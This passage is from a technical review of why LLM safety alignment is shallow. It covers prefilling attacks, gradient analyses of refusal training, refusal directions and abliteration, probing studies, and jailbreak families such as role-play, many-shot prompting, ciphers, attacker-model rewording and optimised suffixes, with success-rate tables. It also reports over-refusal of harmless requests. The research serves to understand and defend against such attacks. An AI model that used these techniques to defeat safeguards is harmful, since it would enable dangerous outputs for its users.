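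That is hard to reconcile with the idea that later tokens stay as they were. But DPO explicitly trains a model away from unsafe responses like these, and this can make one wording of a harmful answer less likely while leaving the model able to produce another. After the same training, prefilling still succeeded 41.6% of the time on the Llama model, down from about 88%, and 60.0% of the time on the Qwen model, down from about 89%. Ordinary safety tuning therefore helps against prefills, but much less than its results on plain requests would suggest.

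### What the training data leave out

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the training examples. Nobody naturally writes a response that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. The data for supervised tuning therefore contains many refusals that start at the first word and almost none that start later.

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill the gap, because the model learns from its own replies instead of from human examples. But as the model gets better at opening with a refusal, compliant openings become rare, so training has few chances to penalise what follows one and teach the model to recover. In the toy example, only one reply in a hundred would contain anything to learn from.

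Preference data may make refusal depend more on the first words of the reply. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the signal distinguishing preferred from rejected responses often lies mostly in their early tokens. A model trained on such pairs can learn to pick the preferred response in most of them from how each response begins.

### The gradient argument

Supervised tuning mostly changes the start of the reply, even though a typical refusal runs to hundreds of tokens and the model is trained on all of them. Missing examples do not fully explain this pattern. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason for it.

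Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would most improve the training score. The gradient sums contributions from every token position. Lyu and colleagues argue that late positions contribute very little, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

They call this property autoregressive consistency. Formally, they assume that for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ in each training response after which the base model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

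$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The argument then has four steps.

1. A model first gives every token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When one token is almost certain, small changes in the scores barely affect the probabilities. With only two options, the sensitivity is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ but about 0.01 when $p=0.99$. For a full vocabulary, Lyu and colleagues prove that the matrix $A_t$ of these sensitivities satisfies $\lVert A_t \rVert^2 < 2\epsilon$ at late positions.

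2. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the scores. If a change in the parameters can move the scores only by a limited amount, with a constant $C$ as the limit, then the gradient of the late probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

3. Supervised tuning tries to raise the logarithm of each correct token's probability. A late token's contribution to the training gradient is therefore smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$, which is close to zero when $\epsilon$ is small. The same reasoning covers DPO, whose gradient combines terms of this kind from the refusal and from the harmful response.

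4. Since the late probabilities are so insensitive to the parameters, an update that mainly serves the early tokens also leaves them nearly unchanged. The model is still almost certain about late tokens after the update, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$, so the argument applies again to the next update. By induction, it holds for the whole of training.

The resulting model has learned to start refusals but otherwise continues text much as the base model would. It therefore continues whatever reply has been started, whether that is a refusal or a harmful answer.

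Step 4 of the proof requires a learning rate small enough for the number of updates, so it covers only a limited amount of training. The bound in step 3 applies only to a single token, and a refusal of 300 tokens has many late tokens whose contributions could add up.

### Whether later tokens are really predictable

A more serious problem is the assumption that each token after the first few is nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. For both types of response, the average probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5.

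With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound in step 1 becomes $\lVert A_t \rVert^2 < 1$, which is true of any set of probabilities, so the mathematics gives no useful result at that level. In the two-option case, sensitivity is highest at 0.5.

Supervised tuning gives the correct token's own score a push of exactly $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. An opening word to which the base model gave a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while late tokens with an average probability of 0.5 get an average push of 0.5. The average push on late tokens is about half as large, but there are far more late tokens than early ones.

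Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They point out that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text because the same thing can be expressed in so many ways. A model may assign a high probability to continuing a refusal but split the probability of the next word between "illegal" and "dangerous". This is a sensible defence of the intuition, but it does not fix the proof, which depends on the probabilities of individual tokens rather than of meanings.

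An average of 0.5 can also hide a lot of variation. *Nudging* (2024) compared base models with their tuned versions as they answered questions. The base model's top choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but those positions included over 80% of the ones where tuning substantially changed the choice of token. Tuning therefore seems to act mainly where the base model is unsure, which fits the gradient argument. By that argument, though, tuning should change choices wherever the base model is unsure, which may include positions after the start of the reply.

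### Whether anything is left to decide

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a different argument that does not depend on tokens being predictable. It applies to reinforcement learning, where training penalises the model for complete replies that are harmful and for drifting from the base model.

Let $h_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes to the gradient of expected harm only through the covariance

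$$\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over the possible earlier tokens. The second term describes how the parameters affect the choice of the token $y_t$. If every possible choice leaves the expected harm the same, $h_t$ does not vary and the covariance is zero. The model might be completely unsure which word comes next, but training on harm has nothing to teach it there.

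Once a reply has become a refusal, whether it says "illegal" or "dangerous" does not affect how harmful it is. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing can change the outcome, and shows that positions beyond it receive no gradient from the penalty on harm.

Real replies rarely have such a sharp horizon. Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided harmful output on 43% of requests even after 40 harmful tokens, so later tokens could still affect whether the output was harmful. For these cases, Young defines the harm information at a position as the average variance in expected harm due to the choice of token there, and proves that the gradient is at most a multiple of the square root of the harm information.

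The toy example shows how this limits learning. After a compliant opening, the reply is harmful with probability 0.9, which gives a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Before tuning, 70% of replies reach that point, so the harm information there is $0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.063$. Once tuning has cut that share to 1%, the harm information is 0.0009. The ceiling on the gradient has then fallen by a factor of about eight, and the model's remaining weakness is entirely at that step. The example puts numbers on the point Qi and colleagues made about reinforcement learning.

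Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works. This seems too strong when the harm horizon is not sharp, since training can still use a weak signal. The location of the horizon also depends on the kind of reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety with automatically checkable rewards, and found that their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety-related requests but low on general ones. If a model reasons before it answers, whether the reply is harmful may be decided later, which would give training more positions to act on. Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to prefills also suggests that refusal can be made to persist beyond the first words of a reply.

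Other evidence suggests that the pattern does not require left-to-right writing. *A2D* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a reply in any order over a series of steps. Two safety-tuned diffusion models also differed from their base model mostly in the earliest steps, whatever order they used. This counts against explanations specific to left-to-right prediction, such as Bach and colleagues' argument that gradients weaken at later positions because those tokens depend on longer contexts. It fits better with the idea that the tokens a model produces first tend to determine what kind of reply it gives.

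### A harmful passage late in a refusal

If a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, it should be vulnerable later in the reply as well as at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off an ordinary refusal at a random position, adding the first few words of a harmful answer, and having the model continue from there. The harmful words could therefore come after many tokens of refusal, in a reply that had opened safely.

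The table shows success rates for a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat given extra training on plain refusals. The rates are percentages of the same 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used.

| Length of harmful text (tokens) | At the start of the reply | Inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 75 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| 100 | 84.3 | 85.8 |

The refusal before the inserted harmful text made no visible difference, and as few as 10 inserted tokens could change the reply from a refusal to compliance. The extra training on refusals evidently did not solve the problem either, as one would expect if such training mostly teaches a model how to begin its reply.

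The exact rates may be too high, because Lyu and colleagues counted a success whenever the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This method can greatly overstate success, as it did with the translation attack. It is especially doubtful here because phrases such as "I cannot" tend to come at the start of a refusal. A model that went back to explaining why the request was dangerous, without apologising again, would count as having complied. Having the model continue the same refusals with nothing inserted would show how often this happens. The success rate rose with longer insertions, which suggests that the effect is at least partly real.

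Late insertion offers an attacker little beyond prefilling, since it requires the same control over the reply and has an almost identical success rate. It is more interesting as a test of the claim that safety tuning fails because it affects only the first few tokens. Taken literally, that claim implies that a model should no longer be vulnerable once it has produced a long refusal.

The same failure can occur without any inserted text. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a coding model after fine-tuning on harmful examples had weakened its refusals. In a group of ten requests where the model initially had a moderate preference for refusing, nine replies began with a refusal and then turned harmful. This shows that starting to refuse and continuing to refuse are separate abilities. Because the fine-tuning was designed to damage the model, the result is weak evidence of how often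 an intact model would do this.

The depth of safety training still matters. Lyu and colleagues also tested a model trained to recover from harmful openings, which is the remedy Qi and colleagues propose. A 25-token prefill succeeded on only 3.8% of requests, while the same amount of text inside a refusal succeeded on 18.4%. Lyu and colleagues emphasise this gap and conclude that deeper training is incomplete. But 18.4% is far below the 76.6% for the model without this training, so most of the benefit carried over to a situation the model had never trained on. A reasonable reading is that position was a stand-in for whether the model can return to refusing from whatever text it is continuing.

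The point at which a model commits to complying or refusing can come after the first words. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. When the trained and untrained versions both used this format, the divergence between them grew during the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Forcing the decision to be "refuse" made the reply safe in every case, even before training. The first few words of an ordinary chat reply matter so much because that is usually where the model commits.

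## What happens inside the model when a prefill succeeds

A model that answers a harmful request after a prefill may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which happened. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

### Probes and directions

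As a model processes text, it computes for each token a long list of numbers called activations, which each layer updates. One can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers collect the activations $h$ for requests they have labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a weight for each number so that

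$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations contain information that separates the two groups.

An activation direction is an arrow in the same space. The usual way to find one is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

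Researchers can measure how far a new activation lies along $r$. They can also change the activation while the model is running, by adding $r$ or removing its component along $r$. For example, if $r$ points along the first of two axes, removing that component turns the activation (3, 5) into (0, 5).

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Changing the activations tests whether it does. Because any large change can disrupt a model, a good experiment also includes changes of the same size in random directions.

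### The refusal direction and abliteration

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and selected the most effective direction for each model. Removing this direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model replied to a question about the benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

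Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the model's parameters so that no layer can write to the refusal direction. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. In tests by Arditi and colleagues, the edit raised the attack success rate on Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. On Llama-2 7B, the success rate after the edit was 79.9% without the standard system message but only 22.6% with it, so the edited model could probably still refuse through some other mechanism.

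### Where one direction is not enough

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) looked at 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and the typical cosine similarity between directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused.

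Removing a direction revealed a larger difference. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The single-direction account therefore works best for refusals of harmful requests.

Even there, it has exceptions. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), removing a direction found with Arabic requests eliminated 51% of a small Llama model's refusals in English. Removing the English direction eliminated at most 2% of its refusals when the requests were in a rewritten script that the model could still read. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can each control refusal. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer forms of abliteration that remove several directions and can defeat a defence that withstands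 the removal of one.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that different ways of training the same base model to refuse produced different refusal directions. It compared ordinary supervised tuning, supervised tuning on written safety reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. The direction from reasoning-based tuning differed most from the others in all three model families.

The researchers then added each model's refusal direction to make it safer. In the Gemma model tuned on reasoning, this cut attack success by 18.8 percentage points and left scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge stable. In the Llama model with ordinary supervised tuning, the test score fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a low strength and to zero at a higher one. Guessing would get about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. Qwen's results were in between and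 depended on which layers the researchers changed. In some models, the refusal direction seems to overlap with activity needed for ordinary answers.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests, which the models tended to refuse, with harmless ones, which they tended to answer. The direction could therefore reflect harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two by looking at requests that the model had handled wrongly. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's activations for harmful requests it answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers, they resembled those for other requests the model answered.

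In a further test, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although either direction could make the model refuse the request itself. This is good evidence that a model can register harm without refusing, and the reverse.

These readings can still pick up irrelevant features of the text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's last token explained the harm-direction readings in 71 of 75 training runs. A difference in punctuation between two sets of requests could therefore look like a difference in harm.

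### Kwon's experiment

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) is the most detailed study of prefilling. Kwon trained a harm probe on ordinary requests, using activations at the last token of the prompt, and prefilled the replies with "Sure, here is". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of 100 harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The probe's average score was 0.975 for the requests the model now answered, 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without a prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests. Three other small models showed the same pattern.

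Part of this is true by construction, because a token's activations in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prefill comes after the request, so it can't change the activations on the request, and the probe must give the same score there with or without it. As Kwon acknowledges, the finding is only that the harm representation was strong in the first place. A weak representation could have explained why the model's refusals were so easy to bypass.

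The harm representation still has some influence on the reply. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The probe scored a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one 63–72% of the time, depending on the layer (chance is 50%). The length of the request and the number of alarming words barely predicted whether the model refused. The effect is modest and the sample small, but the result suggests that a strong prefill overrides a signal that would otherwise affect whether the model refuses.

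Kwon's placement of the probe may be a problem, because Zhao and colleagues had found that activations at the end of the whole prompt reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether the request is harmful. But in another of Kwon's tests, the model refused 59% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the probe gave the set an average score of only 0.23, so the probe was not simply predicting refusal. It did depend on phrasing, however, and averaged only 0.49 on unsafe requests worded differently from those used to train it.

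### Restoring the harm signal

If the model detects the harm but the prefill keeps this from affecting the reply, strengthening the harm signal during the reply might restore refusal. Kwon first replaced the activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful requests, and the refusal rate returned to 100%. Using the average from harmless requests had the same effect, because either replacement disrupted the continuation and the model fell back on refusing.

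A narrower change passed this kind of check. Adding only the harm direction throughout the reply restored refusal on 48% of requests, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. Individual random directions varied widely, from 0% to 60%. When Kwon found the direction using one set of requests and tested it on another, the rates were 42% for the harm direction and 13% for random directions.

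Kwon then varied where to add the signal, over a stretch consisting of the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41 |
| First half | 42 |
| Second half, at double strength | 6 |
| Opening token only | 9 |

The early part of the reply evidently matters most, though more than one token is involved. The "first half" includes the prefill. When Kwon left the prefill tokens alone and changed only the tokens generated after them, refusal returned on at most 3% of requests. The signal therefore has to reach the prefill tokens, and extending it to the next few tokens strengthens the effect.

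Kwon got better results by measuring the average difference between the model's activations early in a normal refusal and early in a prefilled answer, then adding that difference to the activations in new prefilled replies. This restored refusal on 74% of requests, while a random change of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The added activity came from a model that was already writing a refusal, which makes the result less surprising. Still, it shows that the model can refuse after the prefill if its activations are in the right state.

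### The base-model control

None of this establishes how the prefill prevents refusal. It might switch off a safety mechanism or simply give the model a text to continue. To distinguish these possibilities, Kwon used the model's attention, the process by which it draws information from earlier tokens.

When Kwon blocked the first nine generated tokens from attending to the prefill, the refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt resulted in a 1% refusal rate, and blocking later tokens from attending to the prefill had almost no effect.

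Kwon repeated the test on base models, which had no safety tuning that a prefill could switch off. The table shows the percentage of replies with harmful content.

| Model | Prefill, no change | Attention to prefill blocked | Equal attention removed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 51 | 18 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68 | 30 | 66 |

Harmful content depended on the prefill about as much in the base models as in the tuned one. The simplest explanation is that prefilling works through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which also makes a base model keep refusing after "I cannot".

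Safety tuning made a difference once Kwon's block had weakened the prefill's effect. The tuned model tended to return to refusing, while the base model's answer deteriorated. The block made a compliant continuation less likely, and the tuned model shifted about eight times as much of that lost probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon could not tell whether a suppressed safety mechanism had become active again or the model had learned to refuse when nothing else is likely. The control therefore shows that a prefill can work without switching off a safety mechanism, but it doesn't rule out that this happens in a tuned model.

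### How far Kwon's results reach

Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and the main models have only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon ran the full set of restoration and attention tests on two of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. Prefilling also worked on tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but less well, leaving refusal rates of 24% and 15%. In the tuned 7-billion-parameter model, blocking attention to the prefill still reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals.

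Kwon detected refusals by matching phrases, a method that can badly overstate how often a prefill succeeds. A manual check supports the basic result, since 45 of 48 prefilled replies with no refusal phrase had harmful content. In the restoration tests, many replies without a refusal phrase were evasive and harmless, so the restored refusal rates probably understate how often the model avoided a harmful answer.

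### What happens as the reply gets longer

A prefill can't change the model's representation of harm at the request, but the model also computes new activations for every token of the reply. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked these activations in four open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-4B and a Gemma 4 model. They converted the activations into scores for words associated with refusal, such as "cannot", and with harm, such as "dangerous". Both sets of scores fell as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal scores had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm scores were still above that level.

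This fits Kwon's account and extends it to newer models, though the decline in the refusal signal could be either a cause or a result of the model's commitment to answering. Yang and colleagues found that strengthening the refusal signal prevented most harmful continuations. On the Gemma model, however, similar changes in random directions worked almost as well, so the refusal signal may not explain the effect there.

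How well probes can detect harm also depends on which token they read. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on conversations with harmful and harmless replies. At the last generated token, the two became harder to tell apart as the reply lengthened. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and probed the activations there, accuracy was over 99.5% across several model families. The models could evidently still detect that a conversation was harmful when they processed the start of a new turn, even though activations at the generated tokens gave little sign of it.

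### Elaborate prompts can change the reading itself

Only text added after the request is guaranteed to leave the harm representation intact. An elaborate prompt comes before the reply, so it can change how the model represents the request. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreak prompts lowered the harm signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested.

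*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt on Llama-3.1-8B and found that their effects differed. Giving the model a persona left the harm signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal, much as a prefill does. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both signals. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active before the reply, yet the model still answered. This is hard to explain if a single refusal direction determines whether the model refuses.

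The harm signal returned once the model was writing the answer, strongly after the persona and rewording prompts and more weakly after the programming disguise. Chua and colleagues conclude that it returns too late to change the reply. Kwon's restoration tests support this, since adding a harm signal only to the later tokens had little effect.

A model may have registered the harm in a prompt even if the reading at the end of the prompt is low. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that probes at the final token missed many jailbreak prompts, even though signs of harm were often readable at earlier tokens.

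Changing a question's format can also keep the refusal signal low without hiding the subject. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave models questions about hazardous subjects in open-ended and multiple-choice form. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused when they were open-ended, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11. It fell to under 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions, and the model almost always chose an answer. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3-8B.

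## How elaborate prompts get past refusals

An elaborate prompt can get past a refusal in two main ways. It can make refusal conflict with something else the model has learned to do, or put the request in a form that safety tuning never covered. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced this division, calling the first cause competing objectives and the second mismatched generalisation.

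### Two ways safety tuning can fail

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them compete, so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a strange way for the text to continue. If the tendency to follow the instruction or continue the text is stronger than the tendency to refuse, the model answers.

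Mismatched generalisation arises because a base model learns from a much wider range of text than safety tuning covers. The model therefore has abilities, such as reading an obscure code, that no safety example involved. It can understand a harmful request in that code without having learned to refuse it.

The internal signals Chua and colleagues measured partly support this division. A persona suppressed only the refusal signal, as one would expect from competing objectives, while rewording suppressed the harm signal, which looks more like mismatched generalisation. The programming disguise suppressed both signals, so a single prompt can apparently work in both ways.

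*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. That caution seems right, because the categories are broad enough to fit almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. It matters more whether they predict which new prompts will work.

### The 2023 experiment

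Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design new prompts, then tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety testing. They labelled every reply by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
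|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 3 | 0 |
| Instruction to open with agreement | 22 | 0 |
| Instruction to avoid refusal phrases | 25 | 16 |
| Request and reply in a standard text encoding | 34 | 38 |
| Most effective role-play prompt from a public website | 75 | 0 |
| A combination of several techniques | 94 | 81 |
| Any of 28 methods | 100 | 100 |

Two controls tested the idea of competing objectives. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to open with a neutral greeting instead of agreement, the success rate fell from 22% to 6%. When the rules encouraged apologies instead of banning refusal phrases, neither model answered any of the requests. The wording of the instructions evidently mattered, although the first difference is only seven successes against two out of 32 requests.

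The lack of safety tuning on encoded requests doesn't fully explain the encoding result, because encoding the request alone worked on only 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Most of the effect required the model to encode its reply as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that the partly written reply influences whether the model refuses, which fits the evidence that refusal depends on a reply's first words. The start of an encoded reply doesn't resemble the start of any refusal the model has learned.

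GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't decode them, so being less capable made it safer here. Wei and colleagues inferred that larger models would keep gaining abilities that safety tuning would have to cover, and that scale alone would not solve the problem.

### Role-play, fiction and persuasion

Role-play prompts tell the model to play a character who answers everything, so a refusal would both disobey the instruction and break character. The popular prompts of 2023 often also specified how each reply should begin, so they overlapped with the instruction to open with agreement. Fiction prompts work similarly, by requesting the harmful content as part of a story. Writing a convincing criminal is a legitimate task, and models have learned to do it well.

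Claude v1.3 seems to have been trained against harmful role-play, and most of the role-play prompts failed on it completely. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format as well as harmful requests.

Persuasion gives the model a reason to help, such as research, teaching or professional work, instead of a character to play. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes such appeals under competing objectives because they push the model more strongly towards being helpful. They are hard to train against because the reason is sometimes true. A fraud investigator and a fraudster can send the same message, and the model usually can't check which of them wrote it.

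### Many example dialogues

Another method fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied this method with up to hundreds of examples. On Claude 2.0, it failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. For requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the rate of harmful responses was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

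The method exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Continuing the pattern competes with refusing, and each further example strengthens the pattern. Anil and colleagues found that the strength of the effect follows a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

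The left side measures how improbable a harmful reply is, on average, so a lower value means a more effective attack. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the examples take effect, and $K$ sets the level the curve approaches.

With invented values of $C=20$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, every fourfold increase in examples halves the surprise. The probability of a single reply is about 0.005% with 4 examples, 0.7% with 16, 8% with 64 and 29% with 256. A method can therefore seem useless with a few examples and become effective with many, although the curve has no sudden jump. The formula gives the probability of particular replies that the researchers had already written. The share of requests that a model answers can be much higher, because many other harmful replies are possible.

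Examples from a wide range of other harmful topics worked about as well as examples on the same subject as the final question, but examples from a single other topic failed. Changing the format of the dialogues shifted the curve relating the number of examples to the chance of a harmful reply up or down, but barely affected its slope. Among models in the Claude 2.0 family, larger ones learned faster and so needed fewer examples. Standard safety tuning made a harmful reply less likely without examples but did not flatten the slope, so it mostly increased the number of examples needed.

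Performance on ordinary tasks, such as answering trivia questions, follows the same kind of power law. That suggests a common mechanism, in which case removing the weakness could also damage a useful ability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A second supposed power law, relating success to the number of attempts at a request, $N$, is less certain. If every request were equally hard, the share still unanswered would shrink exponentially with $N$. Because difficulty varies, the share averaged over easy and hard requests shrinks much more slowly, in a curve that can resemble a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the real curve is not a clean power law, and that an apparent switch to faster growth at high $N$ could come from the limited size of the datasets.

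### Other languages and encodings

Translation, ciphers, deliberate misspelling and splitting a sensitive word into pieces all keep a request intelligible while making it less like the examples used in safety tuning. They work only if the model can recover the request but has not learned to refuse it in that form. An encoding that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5, which was too weak to decode it. Developers can also train models to refuse encoded requests by adding them to the safety data.

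These methods remain popular with specialists. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers, and 19 of them used ciphers. Many of the testers were trying to get past separate filters as well as the model's own refusals, so the collection doesn't show how well ciphers work against refusals alone.

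### Rewording by a second model

In this family of methods, one language model attacks another. The attacking model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply and tries again if the target refuses. A more elaborate version develops several rewordings at once and drops the weak ones. The researcher typically uses an abliterated or otherwise uncensored model as the attacker, so that it doesn't refuse to rewrite the request.

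This is more a way of searching for prompts than a separate reason they work. The rewording it finds may be a story, a professional pretext or an unfamiliar phrasing, so it may exploit either cause. Its advantage is that the attacker learns from the target's refusals which framings to abandon.

### Optimised suffixes and the link to prefilling

The automated search for which prefilling began as a shortcut looks for a string of characters, or suffix, $s$ that makes a chosen opening as likely as possible when added to the request $x$:

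$$\max_s \; P(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x, s)$$

The opening $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is typically a short statement of agreement, the same kind of text that someone would use as a prefill. If $H$ again means that the whole reply is harmful, then

$$P(H \mid x, s) \ge P(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x, s)\,P(H \mid x, s, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The search for a suffix raises the probability that the model opens with agreement, and relies on such openings already being likely to lead to a harmful answer. If a suffix makes the model open with agreement half the time, and 80% of those openings lead to a harmful answer, the attack succeeds at least 40% of the time. A prefill in effect raises the probability of opening with agreement to 1.

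An attacker can get an agreeing opening by asking the model for it, searching for a string that produces it, or writing it into the reply. All three methods depend on the model failing to return to a refusal after that opening, a weakness that Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment.

The link is limited because a string can affect more than the opening of the response. That may be why an optimised prompt worked on Gemma-7B, which resisted most prefills. A string can also become less effective when the prompt changes. Anil and colleagues found that adding one helped greatly when the prompt had no example dialogues but helped much less in long prompts, where it was added to each example, perhaps because the string depends on its position.

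### What still works on current models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of these families on recent models. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a reply as harmful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

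| Family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording with several branches | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Rewording one prompt repeatedly | 7.7 | 4.7 | not run |
| Persuasion, one try | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |

The second row covers only some of the requests. The last row combines six well-known techniques, including encodings, role-play and encyclopedia-style framing. Similar prompts worked on between a third and three-quarters of the requests with GPT-4 in 2023. Here the six techniques succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Wei and colleagues were right that scale alone would not remove the weakness, but developers have evidently been able to train models to resist its familiar forms.

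Part of the gap between the other families comes from the number of tries. The branching method sends several prompts per request, while persuasion sends one. If each persuasive prompt had an independent 3% chance of working on Opus 4.8, at least one of three would work 8.7% of the time, about the same as the branching method. More than half of the branching method's successes on the two Fable models came at its first step. The number of tries doesn't explain the fixed techniques' low success rate, though. Even if all 80 of their successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the six techniques together worked on only about 1% of requests.

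The models' ranking also depends on the scoring, as Nguyen and colleagues found for rankings of attacks. In Franco's data, Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 4.8 if at least three judges must agree, but slightly better if one or two are enough. Fable 5 ranks best under every rule.

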